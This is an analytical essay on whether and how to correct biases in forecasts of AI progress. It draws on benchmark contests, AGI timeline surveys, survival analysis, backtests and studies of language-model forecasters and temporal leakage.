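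Correcting forecasts for a past bias works only if participants haven't already heard about the bias and adjusted for it. People who follow AI closely will have read about past errors, and regular participants remember their own. Organisers could recruit newcomers, but their bias may differ from that of the regulars whose errors were used to calculate the correction. Planners who expect an uplift to be added to their estimates can also adjust them before receiving any feedback on their own projects.

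First forecasts are also less informed, because people make them earlier. The 2021 analysis scored the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way through the time each question was open, while Prieto scored it when the question closed. A correction estimated at one of these points may not suit forecasts made at the other, because a crowd can remove some of its bias as news arrives.

### Asking forecasters what they adjusted

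An outsider can also ask the forecaster how much she has already added to correct her forecast. If her old bias was 10 points and she reports adding 6, the outsider adds only 4. Any mistake in her report carries over into the corrected forecast. If she has really added 6 points but reports 3, the outsider adds 7 and the forecast ends up 3 points too high.

People often can't give such a number. One team that published a scenario of future AI progress had asked AI researchers how much AI assistance was speeding up progress on algorithms. The median answer was a factor of 1.2, but the team's published figure for December 2024 was 1.05. In an online discussion, a team member explained that researchers tend to overlook how much smaller the speedup is for research as a whole than for individual researchers' work. The survey had also used a slightly different starting point, and the team had given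 weight to its own views.

A reader objected that cutting a 20 percent speed-up to 5 percent after seeing the answers could hide a real signal. The reader argued that the size of the cut should depend on whether respondents had already corrected their own estimates. The team member agreed that a smaller adjustment would be right if the survey had asked people to explain their reasoning, including any such correction, and had kept only the answers that showed they understood it. The reader also asked whether the team could commit to a correction before collecting the answers, which would at least prevent it from choosing one to fit its expectations.

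Written explanations may not show whether forecasters have already corrected themselves, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined the 33 explanations given for the revenue question in the 2025 survey and found 22 too vague to show whether the respondent was forecasting annualized revenue or total revenue for the year. Such answers are unlikely to reveal a correction of a few points. Even a careful forecaster may not be able to separate one adjustment from another. In 2022 a forecaster explained online that the jump on MATH was one of several reasons for moving their median date for human-level AI to about 2050, but did not say how much each reason had contributed.

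### Using only forecasts made after the bias became public

An outsider can estimate the correction using only forecasts that people made after they could have read about the bias. Including older forecasts can make the correction useless. Suppose a forecaster's ten old forecasts were too low by 10 points on average, and her five newer ones by 4. The average across all fifteen is 8 points. If her bias is now 4 points, adding 8 to her next forecast would make it 4 points too high on average, which is as far off as it would be with no correction.

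The drawback is that very few cases remain. The 2025 survey came after Prieto's analysis, but it gives only four benchmark errors in percentage points, and they typically differ from their average by about 12 points. If the remaining bias were 4 points, the outsider would need more than nine independent outcomes before correcting for it improved the forecasts on average. At one or two independent outcomes a year, collecting them would take at least five years.

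It is also hard to say when the bias became publicly known. The jump on MATH was news in 2022, and a month before Open Philanthropy published Prieto's analysis, the Metaculus crowd's forecast for MATH in June 2023 was already too high. Some forecasters had probably adjusted by then, while others may never have read about the jump or the analysis.

Each new set of results can also lead forecasters to change their next forecasts. Epoch AI concluded that overestimating SWE-bench Verified was not a reason for forecasters as a whole to change much, although some individuals should. Whoever corrects the forecasts for 2026 has to guess how many forecasters took that advice. If an outsider establishes that 4 points of bias remain and publishes the figure, forecasters can add the 4 points themselves, and the outsider will need another set of outcomes to find out whether they did.

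## How would one correct a forecast of when something will happen?

The benchmark forecasts for 2025 all resolved when the year ended, whether the scores were high or low. But a forecast that machines will outperform people at every task by 2042 may stay open until 2042 or later, and the event may never happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that the field has no resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of valuable work at least as well as people.

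A forecaster predicting when an event will happen spreads her probability over future years and assigns some to the event never happening. The year she quotes is usually the median, the one by which she thinks the event is 50 percent likely to have happened. If she thinks it has only a 40 percent chance of ever happening, her forecast has no median year.

### Early arrivals resolve first

Suppose a forecaster predicts year 5 for each of nine milestones, and one arrives each year from year 1 to year 9. The average arrival is in year 5, so her forecasts have no bias. But after four years only four milestones have arrived, and all four were early, by 2.5 years on average. If she moves the other five forecasts 2.5 years earlier, they fall in the middle of year 3, which has already passed. Those five milestones will arrive two years later than she first predicted, on average.

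The false bias fades slowly. The resolved milestones are still 1.5 years early on average after six years and half a year early after eight, and the average error reaches zero only when the last milestone arrives.

She can avoid the problem by fixing the deadline and counting every milestone. This turns a date forecast into a probability forecast, which she can recalibrate in the usual way. For example, a 50 percent chance for each of nine milestones by the end of year 5 implies an average of 4.5 arrivals, and five arrived. The experts' forecast of an 8.6 percent chance of an Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 also had a fixed deadline.

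Such a count will soon be possible for some AI milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, run by the research project AI Impacts. Their combined forecasts gave at least a 50 percent chance by 2028 to several milestones, including an AI system that builds a payment-processing website from scratch and one that writes a song listeners can't tell from a popular musician's new one. Anyone who wants to measure the bias of these forecasts should fix the full list of milestones now and count how many have arrived by the end of 2028, because a list of only those that arrived early would show a bias even if there was none.

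### Using the milestones that have not arrived

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They don't know how long those patients will live, but they know that each survived at least until the trial ended. Survival analysis is a set of methods for using this partial information.

In the example, nine milestones were outstanding in the first year, eight in the second, seven in the third and six in the fourth. Four milestones arrived over those 30 milestone-years, so the yearly chance of arrival, which statisticians call the hazard, was 4/30, or 13.3 percent. If the hazard stays constant, half the milestones will have arrived after about 4.8 years. This is close to the forecast of 5 years and far from the 2.5-year average of the resolved cases.

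The same count can test a forecaster who has stated a full distribution:

hazard ratio = arrivals observed / arrivals that her yearly chances implied

If a forecaster's median is 5 years and the chance of arrival is the same every year, that chance is 12.9 percent. Over 30 milestone-years, she should expect 3.9 arrivals. Four occurred, so the ratio of actual to expected arrivals is 4/3.9, or 1.03, and she has nothing to correct.

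The precision of the estimate depends on the number of independent arrivals. With four, the ratio has a standard error of about 50 percent. To tell a ratio of 1.5 from a ratio of 1 by two standard errors, the forecaster needs a record in which her forecasts implied about 16 independent arrivals.

### Three corrections to one distribution

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts put the date at 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

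The 2050 figure is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Multiplying by 0.8, the probability that it does, removes that condition and gives 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050, 60 percent by 2065 and 80 percent by 2100. The median is about 2057. These figures combine the medians of separate answers, so they may not match any one expert's view, but they serve as a distribution to correct.

Suppose an outsider has reason to think that the median should be 2047, ten years earlier. Let F(t) be the probability of arrival within t years of 2026. There are at least three ways to make the change:

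1. Shift every date by d years, so that F′(t) = F(t + d). Here d is 10.
2. Multiply the remaining time by a factor m, so that F′(t) = F(t/m). Here m is 0.68.
3. Multiply the yearly chance of arrival by a factor h. The probability that the event has still not happened is then the old one raised to the power h, so 1 − F′(t) = (1 − F(t))^h. Here h is 1.6.

The table assumes a constant yearly chance between the dates that the panel gave.

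| Arrival by | No correction | Shift of 10 years | Same shift, given no arrival by 2026 | Remaining time × 0.68 | Yearly chance × 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2030 | 7% | 22% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| 2040 | 22% | 40% | 29% | 34% | 33% |
| 2047 | 35% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 54% | 64% | 57% | 68% | 71% |
| 2100 | 80% | 80–84% | 76–81% | 80–90% | 92% |

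The plain shift gives a 16 percent chance that AGI had arrived by 2026, which the panel knew to be false. To condition on the event not having happened, the outsider removes that 16 percent and rescales the rest:

F″(t) = (F′(t) − F′(0)) / (1 − F′(0))

Most of the correction disappears once the outsider conditions on the event not having happened. The median moves back from 2047 to about 2053, and the probability for 2030 returns to the original 7 percent. With this distribution, no shift, however large, would bring the conditioned median earlier than about 2052.

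The other two corrections never move probability into the past, and they agree closely until about 2050 but differ in the tail. The panel did not say what happens after 2100, so the last row contains ranges. The lower figure applies if AGI never arrives after 2100, and the higher one if the yearly chance stays at about 2 percent. Changing the remaining time doesn't affect an event that never happens, so "never" can keep its full 20 percent. Multiplying the yearly chance cuts the probability of no arrival by 2100 from 20 to 8 percent. An outsider who multiplied it only to get an earlier median would also have become much more confident that AGI is possible at all.

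Each correction suits a different cause of error. A shift suits a forecaster whose information is out of date by a known amount. A time factor suits one who is right about what remains to be done but wrong about the speed. A higher yearly chance suits one who underestimates how often breakthroughs happen. Neither a single median nor a handful of early arrivals is enough to identify which error the forecaster made.

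By the break-even condition, moving the forecast dates ten years earlier reduces the bias only if they are more than five years too late. Multiplying the forecast wait by 0.68 reduces the bias only if the real wait is less than about 0.82 times the forecast wait.

### A time factor in use

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, multiplied the remaining time in their own forecast. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave figures for how AI would develop. By early 2026, progress on the measurable ones was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Their scenario went from full automation of coding to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, over the course of 2027. At 65 percent of the pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029:

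new date = April 2025 + (old date − April 2025) / 0.65

The end of 2027 is 2.75 years after April 2025, and 2.75/0.65 is 4.2 years.

The factor depends on the averaging method. The two researchers prefer averages that group similar predictions, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but they consider this a worse indicator. With a factor of 58 percent, the scenario would finish around the end of 2029, and with 84 percent, in mid-2028. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 75 percent.

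They don't expect the pace to stay constant, because they think growth in computing power and research staff will slow, while AI's help with research may speed things up. The factor also comes from quantities one can already measure, and nobody knows whether the dates of full automation will slip in the same proportion. The factor is still a good check on the forecast because it uses every prediction that has come due, including those that were too low.

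### Why a revision is not an error

When there are no outcomes to compare with forecasts, people often point to how forecasters have changed their minds. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, gives the year by which the combined forecast put the chance of this at 50 percent.

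| Survey year | Respondents | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Every occupation can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 answers were not published until September 2026. The paper on the 2023 survey gives the 2022 survey's forecast as 2060, while Portfolio gives 2059.

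None of these changes is a forecast error, because an error can only be measured against an outcome. If machines reach the first milestone in 2060, the 2016 forecast was a year too late, the 2024 forecast was 18 years too early, and the revisions made the forecast less accurate. If they reach it in 2030, every survey's forecast was too late and every revision made the forecast more accurate.

A run of revisions in one direction can still show that forecasters adjust slowly, as in Nordhaus's test. But a median date should move later when nothing happens. For example, if the yearly chance is a constant 12.9 percent, the median is always five years away, so each uneventful year moves it one year later. Three moves towards earlier dates are therefore somewhat surprising. Different people answered each time, though, and 12 of the 19 years of movement came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared,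 so there may have been only one surprise.

One might try to correct the latest median by extrapolating past revisions. The median date moved five years earlier between the last two surveys. If it kept moving at that rate, the forecast date and the current date would coincide in 2027, or in 2029 at the average rate since 2016. Neither calculation is evidence about AI itself, since forecasters' changes of mind have no fixed relation to what remains to be built.

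Changes of wording can also look like revisions. The two columns for 2024 are 56 years apart, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about its 2022 tournament, reports that superforecasters put the arrival of "advanced AI" at 2060 and experts at 2046. Compared with the 2026 panel's 2047 and 2050, the superforecasters seem to have moved 13 years earlier and the experts four years later. But the 2022 question required a system that could, among other things, pass as human in a two-hour test and learn an old Atari game, and it did not assume arrival before 2100, so we can't tell how much of either change was a change of mind.

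In Hadshar's figures, the superforecasters gave a 21 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In an unpaid survey soon afterwards, superforecasters from the same tournament gave only a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070. The two questions defined AGI differently, and fewer people answered the first, but the later date should have had the higher probability. A correction of a few years would be small compared with a difference like this.

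### Dates that moved both ways

The best-documented individual revisions come from the AI Futures Project. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the AI 2027 scenario. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

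The dates then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI system that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens the remaining time by about 27 percent in a simple extrapolation. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only small changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By November, METR had found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then expected an AI system that could replace all of a company's researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody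 deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo had previously given such a system a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

In early 2026, an outsider who corrected the group's dates in the direction of the last revision would have moved them later, just before the group moved them earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of the November changes should have come months before, but he still puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at under 50 percent. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a gap between METR's trend and real tasks, which is another reason to doubt the early dates.

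A forecast date can move later even when progress speeds up, if the forecaster had expected it might speed up more. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that AI had probably advanced somewhat faster in 2025 than its historical rate. He had thought that it might advance much faster, so he lowered his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 to 15 percent, and by the start of 2033 from 50 to 45 percent.

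Greenblatt's revision shows why a distribution is more useful than a median. He cut the chance of arrival before 2029 from 25 to 15 percent, but barely changed the chance of arrival between 2029 and 2033 if it hadn't happened earlier. That went from 25/75, or 33 percent, to 30/85, or 35 percent. Neither a single shift nor a single factor would reproduce this change.

Forecasters can also keep nearly the same date as time passes. According to Hadshar, Metaculus users' median for "weakly general AI", the site's less demanding AGI question, was 2028 in October 2022. The median moved later between 2025 and 2026, and Metaculus's question list for July 2026 gave August 2028. By then the expected wait had shrunk from more than five years to two. The recent change need not mean that users lost confidence in AI progress, since a year without the event is enough to move a median later.

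### AI models that predict too late

Language models also forecast dates, and their errors seem to run in one direction. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models to predict when many of them would happen, and scored each model only on advances that came after its training data ended. All six predicted dates that were too late.

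| Model | Training data end | Median delay of predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | December 2023 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 6.5 months |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 10 months |
| GPT-OSS | June 2024 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 13 months |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 26 months |

Some of this delay comes from the choice of questions. Every advance in the set had happened by March 2026, as if someone had scored the nine milestones after year 4. GPT-5.4's questions covered only the seven months after its training data ended, so any date after March 2026 counted as late. The set left out advances that are still to come, including any that the model might have predicted too early. Even an unbiased forecaster would look late on such a test.

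But selection can't fully explain the differences between models. The training data for LLaMA 3.3 and GPT-4o both ended before the first advance, so the two models were forecasting the same events, yet GPT-4o's median delay was 22 months longer. At least one of them has a bias of its own. The models also tended to pick the same few dates repeatedly, which suggests habit more than a judgement about each advance.

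Wu and colleagues report that always guessing the average date of the scored advances would have beaten every model, but no one could have forecast this way because the average is calculated from the actual dates. They also gave GPT-4o and a group of people the same background material and asked them to date 100 AI advances. The people were more accurate, but they answered after many of the advances had happened and may have guessed that the dates were in the past.

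A small part of the study asked models about events that had not yet happened. In April 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer, was 79.6 percent, the researchers asked the models when it would reach 83. All of them gave a date later than May, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4. But this was one of a set of open questions, and the events that happen soonest resolve first, so the early results will tend to overrepresent forecasts that were too late.

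GPT-4o's forecast dates were too late by a median of 26 months, and GPT-5.4's by 6.5 months. Moving GPT-5.4's dates 26 months earlier would therefore make the typical date 19.5 months too early. Even a correction of 6.5 months is doubtful until someone has asked GPT-5.4 about a list of possible advances, fixed beforehand, and counted those that didn't arrive.

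## Would a correction learned from earlier AI forecasts have improved later ones?

Benchmark forecasts allow a fuller test of a correction than forecasts of dates do, because several rounds of them have resolved. Nobody seems to have published such a test for AI capability forecasts, but the published numbers are enough for a small one. The result depends heavily on which past errors the correction uses. A correction based on the two best-known results of Steinhardt's first contest nearly doubles the squared error of the 2025 survey's benchmark forecasts, while one based on all four results cuts it by about a third.

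### A fair backtest

A backtest applies a rule to past forecasts using only what people knew at the time. For a bias correction it has five steps:

1. Pick a past date and collect the forecasts that had resolved by then.
2. Estimate the correction from them, and settle every other choice, such as the scale and the weight on recent errors.
3. Apply the correction to forecasts that people made after that date.
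4. Score the corrected and uncorrected forecasts against the outcomes.
5. Move the date forward, add the newly resolved forecasts and repeat.

The third step excludes forecasts made before the date, even if they resolved after it. The people who made them had not yet seen the errors either, so a correction would seem to improve their forecasts more than those of people who had had a chance to adjust.

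The rules to compare are no correction, a full shift by the average past error, a smaller shift, a decaying average that favours recent errors, and a fitted trend that replaces the forecast. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, give one reason to favour recent data. They predicted how accurately 19 AI models would answer the next year's questions, using only results on earlier years' questions. Using the latest year's accuracy as the prediction gave an average error about a third smaller than using the average of all earlier years. But the models were fixed and only the questions changed, so the finding may not apply to human forecasters' errors.

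### The first contest's errors applied to 2025

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) scored the contest's first round. Outcomes exceeded forecasts by 1.94 logits on MATH (12.7 percent forecast, 50.3 percent actual) and by 0.44 on MMLU (57.1 and 67.5). Adding the average error of 1.19 logits to a forecast of 50 percent raises it to 77. In percentage points the average error is 24, and adding that to the survey's forecast of 88 percent for SWE-bench Verified would give an impossible 112.

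The table adds 1.19 logits to the median forecasts for the four benchmarks in the 2025 survey that are scored in percent.

| Benchmark | Forecast (%) | Corrected forecast (%) | Outcome (%) | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88 | 96.0 | 80.9 | −7.1 | −15.1 |
| Cybench | 62 | 84.3 | 82 | +20 | −2.3 |
| OSWorld | 60 | 83.2 | 72.6 | +12.6 | −10.6 |
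| FrontierMath | 40 | 68.7 | 40.7 | +0.7 | −28.0 |

The correction raised the average squared error from 152 to 283. It nearly removed the error on Cybench and slightly reduced it on OSWorld, but it made an almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath much worse. The corrected FrontierMath forecast of 68.7 would not have looked absurd at the time, since Epoch AI's analyst had expected in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50 percent.

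The survey's errors average +0.27 logits. A correction of 1.19 would have broken even only with a remaining bias of at least 0.60, so it had the right sign but was far too large.

The test is limited because different people made the two sets of forecasts. The bias may have shrunk because the survey's respondents expected faster progress than the contest's forecasters, or because everyone had heard about MATH by then. The correction might have done better if the contest's forecasters had answered again in 2025.

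### Other rules and other training data

The shrunken shift uses the same two errors. They are 1.5 logits apart, so their average has a standard error of 0.75 and the plug-in weight is 0.72. The decaying average starts at zero and updates once a year, with a weight of 0.5 on the newest error. The errors are +1.19 logits in 2022, −0.34 for the Metaculus crowd on MATH in 2023, and +1.52 for the tournament experts on MATH in 2024. The three updates set the correction to +0.60, +0.13 and +0.82 in turn.

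| Rule | Correction (logits) | Average squared error (points) | Average squared error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 152 | 0.42 |
| Full shift, MATH and MMLU | +1.19 | 283 | 1.20 |
| Shrunken shift, MATH and MMLU | +0.86 | 159 | 0.69 |
| Decaying average | +0.82 | 149 | 0.65 |
| Full shift, all four contest benchmarks | +0.58 | 97 | 0.45 |

The last row adds the contest's two image and video benchmarks, where the errors were small and had opposite signs. Leaving them out after seeing the outcomes means selecting the contest's two largest errors. There is still a case for doing so, because the 2025 benchmarks all test systems built on language models and Prieto found that bias depends on the type of question. A fair backtest would have fixed the reference class in August 2021, and it is hard to say which one a careful person would have picked.

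The gain in the last row also comes entirely from Cybench. On the other three benchmarks, the same correction raises the average squared error from 70 to 111. If errors are measured in logits, every correction in the table does worse than no correction. Logits give more weight to misses near 100 percent, such as the forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which was already too high.

Trend replacement can be tested with a published forecast from about the same time. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted a line to AI models' ratings from user votes by release date, then a curve relating those ratings to benchmark scores. In February 2025 they forecast 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 66 percent on Cybench for January 2026. The errors were −6.1 and +16, slightly smaller than the survey's −7.1 and +20 and in the same directions.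 On RE-Bench the trend gave 0.73, far below the outcome of 1.13, while the survey's forecast of 1.1 was nearly exact. The RE-Bench trend came only from systems with a simple setup, and Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored gains from letting systems compute for longer before answering.

The method had been chosen with a backtest on 38 models, sorted by release date into four groups. Each candidate method was fitted to the first group and tested on the second, then fitted to the first two and tested on the third, and so on. Predicting scores directly from the release date gave a typical error of 12.5 points, and predicting them by way of the ratings gave 9.5. Only models that set a record counted in the test, so these figures rest on few cases.

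### Moving the date forward

The correction of +1.19 can also be applied to other forecasts made after the first contest resolved. It would have raised the Metaculus crowd's forecast for MATH in June 2023 from 76.3 to 91.4 percent. The outcome was 69.6, so the error would have grown from −6.7 to −21.8 points. For 2024, it would have raised the tournament experts' forecast for MATH from 80 to 92.9 percent, closer to the outcome of 94.8, although that outcome comes from a question with different rules. It would have raised the expert panel's 2026 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro from 14 to 35 percent, and GPT-5.2 has already reached 33 with part of the year remaining.

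The closest thing to a test on the same people is Hypermind's next round, which closed in August 2022. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MMLU outcome was far outside the range forecast in that round. Steinhardt had already publicly called the median forecast of 72.5 percent too low. The correction would have raised that median to about 90 percent, and some increase was clearly needed. On MATH, the outcome fell within Hypermind's range, so a correction as large as 1.19 would probably have made the forecast worse.

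A proper series of forecasts would follow the same forecasters through many rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away and tracking each forecaster's accuracy.

A correction for one-sided errors may not help much, even with a larger record. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) studies online prediction markets, which overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. A recalibration fitted to markets that had resolved before 2025 lowered the Brier score of later ones by only 1.5 percent, too little to rule out chance. Correcting the price from a day after each market opened helped more, lowering the score from 0.230 to 0.224, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. Replacing the final market price with the average frequency for that type of market was much worse, raising the score from 0.141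 to 0.249.

### Which questions people ask

Contest organisers tend to choose new and difficult benchmarks, since forecasts are of little use for a test that AI systems have almost mastered. A reader commenting on *AI forecasting one year in* pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an older language test, had gone from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of its introduction. If young benchmarks often jump like this, a correction learned on them will be too large for older ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes a similar selection beyond benchmarks, with forecasting platforms favouring topics that competitive forecasters find interesting.

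Backtests can also mislead when many outcomes share a cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a forecaster in 2023 who guesses the winner of the next US presidential election and bases every political forecast for 2025 on that guess. If the guess is right, she beats a more careful forecaster on dozens of questions. Similarly, a correction that assumes fast progress can do well in a one-year backtest if one strong AI system happens to arrive in time.

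In the first contest, the correction depended heavily on one release. If Minerva's result had come out a day later, the MATH error would have been −0.66 logits, and averaging it with the MMLU error would have given a correction of −0.11 instead of +1.19.

### Ceilings and revised benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that a benchmark can't distinguish between systems if it is far too hard or far too easy for them. Near the top of the scale, forecasts have little room to be too low, so a bias toward low forecasts learned in the middle of the scale shrinks or reverses there, even if forecasters haven't changed. Converting scores to logits allows for this only if the ceiling is really 100 percent. The systems that Epoch AI had run on SWE-bench Verified had together solved only 87 percent of the problems. The faulty tests that OpenAI found would put the ceiling for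 an honest system nearer 84 percent, but the corrected forecast was 96 percent. Some respondents also forecast scores above 1.82 on RE-Bench, the highest average that its developers thought possible.

A revised outcome can also change the result of a backtest. With the OSWorld score that Epoch AI first published, 66.3 percent, the +0.58 correction lowers the survey's average squared error from 123 to 108. With the later figure of 72.6 percent, the same correction lowers it from 152 to 97. A backtester should therefore record which version of each outcome was available on the date of the test.

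Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence on AI progress up to August 2026. The audit is a preprint by a single author and covers 62 selected AI systems, not all of them. Several of its findings bear on corrections:

- **Few systems link computing power to ability.** Only seven of the 62 have both an estimate of the computing power used to train them and a METR time horizon. A forecaster who wants to replace expert judgement with a trend in computing power has very little to fit.
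- **Most of the measurements come from one source.** METR's programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73.2 percent. By Costa's measure of concentration, the evidence is worth fewer than two equally large sources, so an error in METR's method would affect most of the record.
- **A new version can stretch the scale.** Costa compared seven systems on METR's old and new task sets. Where one system's horizon was twice another's on the old tasks, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new ones. A bias of one doubling on the old tasks would then be about 1.2 doublings on the new ones.

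The last of these estimates is rough. Costa calculates that detecting a 10 percent change in scale would require testing 23 to 31 systems on both versions. Scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, moved almost one for one in logits but not in points. This supports estimating corrections in logits, though it comes from only six systems. Costa wants every dated forecast to come with a backtest whose rules are fixed in advance.

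### Can AI systems replay the past?

Weather services made up for a shortage of past cases by running their current model on old dates. A similar test seems possible with an AI system whose training data ends on a known date. Researchers could repeatedly ask a system trained on data up to January 2025 to forecast that year's benchmark scores, then compare its forecasts with the actual scores. The resulting correction would apply to that system's own forecasts, because its errors are weak evidence of bias in human experts.

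The direction of a model's bias can depend on the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three AI models on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and all three overestimated the chance of "yes". GPT-4o's forecasts were 12 percentage points too high on average. But when Wu and colleagues asked models about scientific advances, GPT-4o leaned strongly towards "no". It scored −0.6 on their index, which runs from −1 (always answers "no") to +1 (always answers "yes"). GPT-5.4 scored +0.2 and LLaMA 3.3 scored +0.8. A correction fitted to GPT-4o on the scientific questions would push GPT-5.4 further towards "yes", which it already favours.

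The greater danger is leakage, where a system's training data contains information from after the date it is supposed to be forecasting from. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leaked knowledge as a pull towards the true answer. Suppose a system without leakage would give a 20 percent chance to an event that did happen, and leaked knowledge moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60 percent. The error falls from +0.8 to +0.4, so the squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.16, a reduction of three-quarters. Moving the forecast only 30 percent of the way would still remove 51 percent of the squared error.

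Leakage also distorts an estimate of bias. If it halves every past error, it halves the average error too, so a correction based on that average will be half as large as it should be for events whose outcomes weren't available to the system.

*TEMPO* (2026) describes leakage as the use of any later knowledge, so a system can leak without having memorised the outcome. For example, a system that knows how well o3's approach worked could forecast a high FrontierMath score for 2025 without having seen the score. Instructing the system to ignore what it learned later doesn't solve the problem, because language models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge dates from after a given day (*All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, 2026).

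Leakage is also hard to detect. The usual check compares a system's accuracy on questions that resolved before and after its training data ended. But accuracy fades with time even without leakage, because models know more about events close to the end of their training data. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training data ended, so leakage was impossible. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. The three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* had Brier scores about a third worse on a "clean" subset of 414 questions, but the human crowd's score was also about a fifth worse on it, so some of the difference came from harder questions.

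Zhang and Stadie propose two better checks for leakage. The first looks for a sudden rise in error at the date the training data ends, because error should rise there suddenly if the model memorised outcomes but gradually if it relied on legitimate knowledge. The second compares the model with one whose training data ended before any of the questions resolved. They tested five models that the usual check had flagged and found no significant leakage at the dates they examined.

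Researchers can avoid testing AI systems on outcomes the systems may already know by using only outcomes from after the training data ended. That leaves few cases, and asking more systems the same questions doesn't add any. The training data may also include people's published forecasts, in which case the systems could repeat the human bias.
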